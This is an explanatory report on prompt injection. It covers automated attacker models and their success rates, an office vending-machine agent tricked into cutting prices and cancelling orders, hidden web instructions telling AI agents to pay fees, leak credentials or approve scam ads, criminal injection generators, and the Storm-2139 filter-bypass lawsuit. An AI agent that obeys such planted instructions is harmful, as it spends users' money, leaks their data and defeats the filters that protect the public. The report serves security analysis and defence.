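OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, using scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to the company's post on *GPT-Red*, the model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Some of this advantage came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Automated attackers have probably gained ground since 2025, when human participants as a group clearly beat the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used,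 although the two contests had different rules.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent took orders and set prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested.

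### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol.

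Differences between the tests may explain why these figures seem to conflict with the 93.8% and 45.0% that Yin and colleagues reported two months later. OpenAI's most striking results concern direct injection, while Yin and colleagues tested indirect injection. They also attacked Luna and Terra, not Sol, and set the models to reason less than OpenAI did in its tests.

The closest comparison is OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, in which fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. That rate is per attempt, so it should be compared with the 18.3% for single attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra, not the 45.0% for ten attempts.

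The attackers' training probably explains much of the remaining gap. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 models, so the attacker adapted last, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on some whole types of task, all of which it had kept out of the model's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Some of these attacks were chosen for their strength, so ordinary attackers would do worse. But PromptArmor's attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol a third of the time. The training seems to have made GPT-5.6 much better at resisting GPT-Red and older attacks, but to have protected it considerably less against attackers it was not trained on.

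### Newer models

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 against a group of AI agents that searched for injections together, sharing notes and their best results (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The group was a strong attacker, though its agents, unlike attack models trained by reinforcement learning, had no special training as attackers.

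In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent booked a chemistry lesson. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it would follow other instructions from a third party. Scenarios with harmless goals test only whether the model ignores third-party instructions. They may therefore make a model look easier to exploit than it is, although attackers can sometimes combine innocent-looking steps to cause harm.

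| Target | Scenarios breached within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model. The strongest attacker, which also used Gemini 4 Argon to run its attacking agents, breached 13% of scenarios, and 34% with about twice as many attempts. When three older Gemini models ran the agents instead, none breached a single scenario within 150 attempts. Google would have missed the new model's weaknesses if it had tested only with the older attackers.

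Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini without the filters and other defences that surround it in Google's products, so the products should be harder to attack than the model they tested. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker breached six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

PromptArmor's tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were less demanding because the company based its attacks on known flaws instead of training an attacker model against those targets. Results for smaller models in each family call for similar caution. In AgentDyn, a fixed injection never worked on GPT-6-Luna, but the trained attacker succeeded in nearly half the cases.

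## Hidden instructions on the web and attack tools for sale, 2026

The attackers in these experiments revised their injections until some worked. Most injections found on public websites are far cruder, and many have nothing to do with crime. In 2026, Google, several security companies and a team of academic researchers described injections they had found on the web, and the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling software to generate injections.

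### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for indirect injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. False alarms were the main difficulty. A simple search for phrases common in injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, returned mostly harmless pages, because research papers, blog posts and security articles about injections often contain the same phrases.

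Google therefore worked in three stages. Software first picked out pages containing common injection phrases. Gemini then classified the intent of the suspicious text and checked whether it fit the surrounding document, to distinguish, for example, an attack quoted in a security article from an instruction to an AI assistant placed in a recipe. Finally, people reviewed the results. This order saves money because only pattern matching is cheap enough to run on billions of pages, but the later stages cannot catch an injection that the first one missed.

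Many of the injections were pranks. One told AI assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Some website owners asked AI assistants to include useful context in summaries of their pages, which Google considers benign. Some businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and in at least one case the text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading.

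A small number of injections were meant to steal data. SecurityWeek reports that some instructed the AI to collect details such as login credentials and email them to a given address, though the example in Google's own post came from a website owner who was experimenting. Other injections were meant to make an assistant delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found few advanced attacks and little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, the year EchoLeak became public.

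Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary in size, which might explain part of the increase if Google compared raw numbers. Google sees the rise as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

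The scan covered mainly static pages in English. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also contains no private email, the route by which EchoLeak reached Copilot. A search for known phrases would also miss injections that read like ordinary business text, the kind that tended to work on GPT-5 in tests by Hofer and colleagues. Google's search method may therefore partly explain the low sophistication it reports.

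### An independent count

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) provides the counts that Google left out. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, so more than half were false alarms. The injections were on 9,676 pages, about one in every 124,000 addresses searched. These counts are minimums, because the search could miss disguised injections and those in other languages.

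The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines that index internet-connected servers, then sorted all 15,387 by purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal details or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
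| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Website operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, mainly to target programs that collect web content for AI systems. Much of this activity is therefore a dispute over who may use a site's content. Only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to steal data. Nine of them asked for a system message and four for other secrets. These 13 were aimed mainly at customer-support assistants, which may have access to customers' records, so even a rare attack could do serious harm.

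Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, and the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small open models given pages that software had reduced to plain text. That conversion removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human visitors, so the sentence looks like part of the article. Commercial models followed the injection in five of 800 runs. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

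The models had no tools, so this test measured whether they would follow an injection, not how much damage they could do. Nobody had adapted the injections to the models either, so a model that ignored them could still be easy to hijack with an adaptive search, as in the 2025 tests of published defences.

### A scam page aimed at an AI reviewer

The clearest attempt to defeat a content filter was in a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which used a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructed any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the page, which the team had reported in December 2025.

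An automated reviewer of this kind is a safety filter because it is meant to keep scams from reaching the public. Like any filter that uses a language model, it has to read the attacker's text. The attacker needs no access to the reviewer, and the scam doesn't have to look honest if the reviewer follows the instruction.

The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden or disguised in different ways. If a security tool removed most of them, one might still reach the reviewer. Automated attackers also make repeated attempts, but this method is cruder because the scammer would probably learn only whether the advertisement had been approved. Repeating an instruction many times could also make the page look more suspicious.

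Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer. The page is evidence that a scammer thought the attack was worth trying.

Getting past content moderation made up 9.5% of the intents that Unit 42 recorded, making an AI produce irrelevant output 28.6%, and destroying data 14.2%. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only about 1% of the injections they counted. Unit 42's data comes from its own security monitoring, which probably encounters more malicious sites than a general archive does, so its percentages don't describe the web as a whole.

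Unit 42 grades each injection's severity by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. For example, it rates as "critical" an instruction in a personal website's footer that was meant to extract a company's contact data from an AI. The grade reflects the harm that could result if an assistant with access to the data obeyed the instruction, and there is no evidence that one did.

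### Payment requests and fake documentation

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani), published the same week as Google's post, describes ten live web pages found by the security company Forcepoint. One contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a request for a secret access key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so it may have been a puzzle. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but names no victim.

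Sewani takes the reuse of the same text on several sites as a sign of organised tools. People copying a well-known phrase would produce the same pattern, and many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted look like such copies. The companies' findings also overlap (the $5,000 request is on Unit 42's list too), so adding up their cases would count some twice.

The best evidence of an organised campaign comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler published in mid-2026. A website posed as the documentation for programming software. It used hidden text to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and how to pay for it by card or in cryptocurrency. Ten linked software repositories led to similar sites, including a running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had already listed in March.

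Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, then tested it with 26 different models. The agent paid on the first site when running on four of them, two from Meta and two from Google. It had no spending limit, and the test ran in a closed environment with no real money. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. None of the 26 models classified it as genuine when they could compare it with the real site, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so once when they couldn't.

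The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received some payments, but none for the small amount the page requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. People could still have lost money by card, since card payments would not appear in the account's public record. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the scammer may have set the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

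OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's post documents no losses, only payments by its own test agent. A victim count based on the database would therefore include at least one case with no known victim.

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against these attacks and advertise it in the same posts. That gives them a reason to stress the danger, though the pages they found are still real. The academic count supports a more cautious conclusion than the companies' statements that criminals are now actively using injections in attacks.

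### Injection generators for sale

Criminals have also begun selling one another tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that puts injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. A buyer doesn't need to know how to hide text from a reader or which instructions to try.

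Criminals might want such a tool because an attack by calendar invitation may require no action from the recipient. Many calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the injected text. In an ordinary scam, the recipient still has to open a link. In Proofpoint's example, the injected text was an instruction to upload data to a location the attacker controlled and then delete the instruction itself.

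The PDF generator produced what looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A hidden sentence in it told an AI agent to send spreadsheets to an outside address. A service that checks files with many antivirus programs found nothing wrong because the file contained no harmful code. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text where this tool had placed it. The company calls the tools experimental and gives no success rates or numbers of buyers or victims.

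Proofpoint, which sells email security, still thinks most criminals have little reason to change their methods, because deceiving people works so well. If 1,000 agents with access to money read the page used in the $3 licence scam and 1% of them paid, the scammer would earn $30, while persuading a single employee to pay a false invoice could bring in thousands. Proofpoint expects more criminals to target AI systems as companies deploy more of them.

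### What "at scale" means outside the laboratory

Large-scale prompt injection on the web has so far mostly meant copying the same text to many places, rather than improving it over many attempts as automated attacks do in the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues grouped their 15,387 injections into 363 basic wordings, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the total. The most common occurred 3,504 times. Part of this similarity comes from their method of searching for known phrases.

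Distribution also takes little effort. About half of the injections were in information that a web server sends with a page but visitors don't see. An operator can add a sentence there once, and the server will attach it to every page. One wording appeared on 1,463 pages but only two sites, so a large number of injections can reflect one person's decision. The criminal generators similarly fill in a template for emails, and Proofpoint doesn't describe any that test their text on a model.

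Filters recognise copied text most easily, although a filter strict enough to block every stock phrase would also block articles about prompt injection. A copied injection can still succeed if it reaches enough weak or badly configured assistants. It is much less likely to work on a well-defended assistant, where an attacker would need the search or training methods used in laboratory research.

Criminals could use some of those methods. Tree search needs only access to commercial models, and Yin and colleagues released a version of their trained attacker. The gap between laboratory attacks and observed crime is therefore probably due more to incentives than to technology. Google adds that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, which made attacks less worthwhile. It expects that to change as agents become more capable and criminals use their own agents to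 reduce the cost of attacks.

### Reports from September to December 2026

Several reports from late 2026 describe new kinds of attackers and targets, but none describes optimised text or a confirmed theft of private data. They are individual cases, so they can't show how common such attacks have become. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for injection detectors, has 32,187 entries based on real injections found on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. That is about twice the number Khodayari and colleagues found, but the collection methods differed, so the gap doesn't measure growth.

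In September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported that a hacking group had put an injection about nuclear weapons inside a malicious program. The injection was meant to disrupt the AI tools that security teams increasingly use to examine suspicious code. The group presumably chose this topic because safeguards make models refuse to discuss it, and a model that refuses to read the file can't detect that it is dangerous.

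In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that each email carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open. If the recipient overlooked it, hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent in its inbox summary. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

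This combination fits Proofpoint's view that criminals prefer to target people. The assistant doesn't need access to money or files, because the recipient takes the harmful action. Limiting its tools would therefore not prevent the attack. An output filter for private data or abuse would not prevent it either, because the summary would contain neither.

The most direct request for private data came from Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had sent instructions to AI agents in its error messages. The messages asked an agent for the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions. A developer discovered the instructions when ordinary requests through Alibaba Cloud's official tool began to fail.

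Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such instructions. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any agent did, though the company hasn't said whether it received any. In the developer's tests, the instructions appeared only when a request was labeled as coming from the official tool. An archive such as Common Crawl would not have recorded them, because its crawler doesn't make such requests.

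## Filter bypass treated as a cyberattack: the Storm-2139 lawsuit and official guidance

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of stealing businesses' access to AI models and selling software that produced sexual images of celebrities despite the models' filters. The alleged scheme had many identifiable victims, unlike most of the injections that researchers found on the web. Microsoft argues that bypassing a filter was itself unlawful, but most of its legal claims depend on the stolen access.

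Software automated the access, but the group's customers wrote their own requests for images, so their method was closer to a jailbreak than to an indirect injection. Microsoft says they used "prompt engineering" and doesn't allege that an attacker model wrote any of the requests.

### What Microsoft alleges

Businesses use the Azure OpenAI Service to run OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, on Microsoft's computers. A business's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. Anyone with the key can use the service at the business's expense.

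In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, the company states that it discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It concluded the keys were stolen but doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all of them. Microsoft's blog post from the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), says the group used credentials "scraped from public sources". Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them.

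Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Providers often offered service tiers at different prices. The tools let people who couldn't write their own code use a stolen key, and the sellers added detailed instructions for producing harmful content. After the lawsuit became public, someone anonymously emailed Microsoft's lawyers and claimed that one of the services had more than 3,500 users. Nobody appears to have confirmed that figure.

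The service had several safeguards against this kind of use. Classifiers checked both the request and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and graded each at one of four levels of severity. By default, the service held text back until the filter had checked it, whereas Bing Chat users in 2023 could see forbidden passages before the filter removed them. Another system looked for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests, and Microsoft employees could review what it flagged. Microsoft alleges that the defendants still generated thousands of harmful images.

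Stolen keys make abuse monitoring less effective. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer, who can explain or correct the problem before Microsoft suspends the account. If the key was stolen, the business that owns it could lose its service, but the thief has nothing to lose from the warning. The same weakness affects any provider that relies on bans to stop repeated attempts, because someone with more stolen keys can switch to another account.

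Microsoft eventually cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, and says in its complaint that the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. Replacing credentials is the ordinary response to a stolen password, and it works even when the thief is skilled at bypassing content filters.

### The businesses and people harmed

The alleged business victims include several US companies, some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The defendants spent money these companies had paid for their own use of the service. Microsoft also counts itself as a victim because its staff and lawyers spent months investigating. It alleges that the group targeted other AI providers too, and that one defendant adapted a tool to use apparently stolen Google credentials.

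Under Microsoft's standard agreement, a customer is responsible when its users break the rules. The quoted clause doesn't mention thieves, and Microsoft treats the customers in this case as victims. A business that left its key in public code might still have to argue about who pays the bill.

The people harmed were mainly the celebrities in the images. Microsoft withheld their names and kept the images and prompts out of its filings to prevent further circulation. The celebrities are not parties to the lawsuit, and the damages Microsoft seeks would go to the company. Members of the group's online channels also posted personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

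The complaint describes stolen credentials and spent funds but does not allege that the group read the business customers' records. The case is therefore evidence about filters for toxic content, not filters for private data.

### Which claims depend on the filter

Microsoft makes seven claims, five under US federal law and two under Virginia law.

| Claim | Conduct at issue | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
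| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation | Stolen access |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting round controls on Microsoft's software | Stolen access and filter bypass |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Supplying tools for getting round access controls | Tools for unauthorised access |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Making or distributing harmful images labelled as Microsoft's | The images |
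| RICO, on organised crime | Running an enterprise through wire fraud and stolen credentials | Stolen access |
| Trespass to chattels | Using Microsoft's computers without permission | Stolen access |
| Tortious interference | Draining customers' accounts and disrupting their contracts | Stolen access |

Every claim incorporates the complaint's general account of the filters, but only the circumvention claim mentions bypassing them in its own paragraphs. That claim relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the defendants, by defeating the filter, reached parts of its software they could not otherwise have used.

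This is the complaint's most novel argument and probably the most open to challenge. A defendant could reply that a person who gets a forbidden picture never sees or copies Microsoft's code, and that the filter controls what the service produces, not who can reach the software. Microsoft might answer that running software counts as using it, and that the law covers access as well as copying. A court could uphold this claim based on the stolen keys, without deciding whether a content filter counts as an access control.

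Access is also central to Microsoft's claims against three defendants it cannot yet name. They allegedly used stolen access but don't appear to have made any images that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft is still suing them for computer fraud, circumvention, trespass and interference with contracts.

A computer-fraud claim would be much harder to make against a paying customer who used a valid key and only bypassed the filter. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people authorized to use a computer don't break the federal computer-fraud law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. No account holder would have lost money to theft, either. Microsoft could still sue for breach of contract, since its customer agreement forbids working around technical limits, and it could try the copyright argument. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot through their own account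 are in roughly this position.

The possible damages are modest for a large company. For each copyright claim, Microsoft asks for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations. At 2,500 violations, the second option comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

### What the court has decided

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed the original complaint on 19 December 2024 against ten unnamed people. The filing was under seal until mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The amended complaint named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

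The federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. Judges can grant such orders on early evidence, without a trial, so the orders are not findings that the defendants stole the keys, made the images or broke any of the laws in the complaint.

The amended complaint still has "Proposed" in its heading, but its case name matches the one on Law360's court-tracking page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), which suggests that the court accepted it. Microsoft dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but it can bring them again. In February 2025, Microsoft was also preparing to refer members of the group to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

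No judgment or arrest appears to have followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions only the court-ordered seizure in its entry for this group. Other entries report later arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt, so Microsoft would probably have included a similar result here. Microsoft's statement that it "severed the group's revenue streams" is its own assessment. After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, which is some evidence of disruption.

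### A top-ranked risk with few recorded incidents

Security organisations treat prompt injection as a leading threat even though they have few confirmed attacks. On 4 August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, released its third list for applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first, as it had on both earlier lists, and disclosure of sensitive information ranked second. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents.

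The ranking depends mainly on practitioners' votes, which OWASP weighted at about 75%, with incident data at about 25%, according to Cyber Security News. If both were scored out of ten and combined in a weighted average, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 7.5, and a risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above 6.7 to overtake it. The incident data came from 7,714 cases in public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail for OWASP to classify them.

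OWASP attributes the gap to companies' defensive efforts. Coker quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." OWASP concludes that the public count understates the risk. This could be true, and if so, a low count would not be a reason to weaken defences.

The count would also be low if criminals rarely attempted injection. Proofpoint gave one possible reason, arguing that deceiving people is still more profitable. Victims might also fail to notice attacks, which is plausible when stolen data leaves through an invisible image. Testing OWASP's explanation would require figures that companies rarely publish, such as how many attempted injections they block and what the attackers were trying to achieve.

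The way incidents are classified could also lower the count of injection incidents. Injection is an attack method and disclosure is a result, so an incident report may record that customer data leaked without establishing that a hidden instruction caused the leak. The security company Invicti (2026) quotes OWASP's authors as saying that they learned more from the disagreements between the vote and the data than from the agreements.

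The incident record better supports the second-ranked risk, disclosure, because it closely matches practitioners' views of that risk. But Coker describes a typical case as an accident in which users enter confidential data that a model later exposes to others. A high number of disclosure incidents is therefore not evidence that attackers often get past privacy filters.

OWASP's third-ranked risk, excessive agency, rose from sixth place. It covers models that have more tools, permissions or independence than their task requires. OWASP recommends reducing all three and designing systems on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get a model to ignore its instructions. The same limits also reduce the damage from a model's ordinary mistakes, so the advice applies regardless of how common injection is today.

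### Why the repair for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection's high ranking matters more because developers have no reliable fix for it, whereas they do for SQL injection. In the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that experienced security staff often assume the two attacks are alike, and may therefore expect a similar fix.

Like SQL injection, several other old attacks work by passing off data as instructions. Engineers have dealt with them by enforcing a boundary between the two. Some processors, for example, tag areas of memory and enforce the tags in hardware, but a language model has no such boundary to enforce.

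David C suggests a different comparison, with an attack on a "confused deputy". This is a program with more authority than its user, who tricks it into misusing that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler, which turns code into a working program, had permission to write to a protected file of billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

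Developers can fix that kind of deputy by making the compiler use the customer's permissions whenever it opens a file the customer has named, so that the computer refuses the request. This works because the program can keep track of whose request it is handling. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably do this once the user's request and a stranger's email are in the same input. He advises lowering the model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text, which applies the same fix outside the model, where ordinary software can enforce it.

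He concludes that companies should treat injection as a risk that will remain, and be wary of any product whose seller promises to stop it. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The history of SQL injection gives this advice some urgency. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had adequate protection. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to safer default settings, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software. The comparison may be too hopeful, because SQL injection declined once websites adopted a fix that worked, and prompt injection may have no such fix.

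He argues from how current models work that there is no complete fix, but he doesn't prove it, and he says only that there is "a good chance" this will hold. A new kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. Designs such as CaMeL already prevent some harmful actions without making the model harder to confuse.

### How much of the attack is new

The confused deputy problem, credential theft and the sale of ready-made tools to criminals are all old. Attacks that use ordinary language also have a precedent, because fraudsters have long talked employees into making payments or giving out passwords, and no company has a complete fix for that either.

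The same kind of persuasion now works on software. An attacker no longer needs to know a programming language to attack a program, and a filter cannot list every sentence that might work. Employees differ from one another and can warn their colleagues about a scam, but thousands of businesses may run the same model, and an attacker can use automation to practise on a copy before approaching any of them.

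Storm-2139 is a weak example of this novelty. The alleged theft would have been a computer crime even if the keys had opened an ordinary storage service, and Microsoft ended it by replacing the keys. EchoLeak is a better example, because the attacker needed no stolen credentials and the email contained no malicious program.

### Is a toxic reply a security breach?

Security specialists usually ask whether an attack exposed private information, altered something or disabled a system. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly by these three effects. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write a racist joke for their own amusement has caused none of these effects in the usual sense, since the system still works and no data has leaked.

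NIST's taxonomy adds categories for generative AI that cover direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks on AI agents and "misuse violations", according to the OECD's summary. Misuse covers attempts to get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system, so NIST treats bypassing a toxicity filter as an attack even if nobody's data is involved. The taxonomy gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary, but it has no legal force and so doesn't settle whether a particular bypass is a crime or a reportable breach.

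Who receives the reply also matters. If a user asks for abusive content and gets it, the provider's rules have failed, and any victim is outside the system, like the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images. A stranger whose hidden instruction makes a company's chatbot insult a customer has changed how the system behaves towards someone else. Security staff would have good reason to call that a breach of the system's integrity, even though no private data has leaked.

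A CVE number is a narrower label that identifies one known flaw in a product. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register that lists these flaws. Authorised organisations, often including the product's own maker, assign the numbers so that everyone can refer to a flaw in the same way. A separate score rates how serious the flaw is, and a flaw can have a number even if nobody has exploited it.

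EchoLeak has a CVE number because it was a specific flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft could fix. A key that a customer leaves in public code would not normally get one, because the product works as designed. Neither would the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in the text they read. A company that checks its software against the CVE list may therefore find no open flaws in an assistant that an attacker could still hijack.

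### What the law requires of the business attacked

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This definition doesn't depend on the attacker's technique. If an injected email makes an assistant send a customer list to a stranger, the company has had a breach, just as if someone had stolen a laptop. A toxic reply that contains nobody's data is not a breach under this definition, and neither is a flaw that researchers report before anyone has used it.

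The company that decides how and why to use the data must notify the regulator of a breach, even if a supplier runs the assistant. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the company without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches.

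These deadlines help little when nobody notices the leak, because the 72 hours begin only once the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Companies must also protect data with measures appropriate to the risk, which can include recording what an assistant sent and where. A company that fails to meet its security or notification duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

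A successful attack doesn't automatically make the company liable. In a December 2023 judgment about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to show that its measures were appropriate, and people can claim compensation for a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse their data. A business that gave an assistant access to medical records and relied on one injection filter might struggle to show this, because adaptive attacks easily beat such filters in published tests.

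The EU's AI Act adds fewer duties for most businesses that suffer an injection. Its main cybersecurity requirements apply to the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions, who must make them resilient to outsiders trying to change how the systems behave, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. This wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection without naming it. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. A typical email assistant is not high-risk, so a company that only uses one has no comparable security duty under the Act.

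David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a screening model recommend an interview. Under the AI Act, the maker of the screening system would have to guard against such manipulation. The employer would have to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as recruitment, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The GDPR's breach rules would probably not apply to the applicant's trick, since the hidden text doesn't expose anyone's data.
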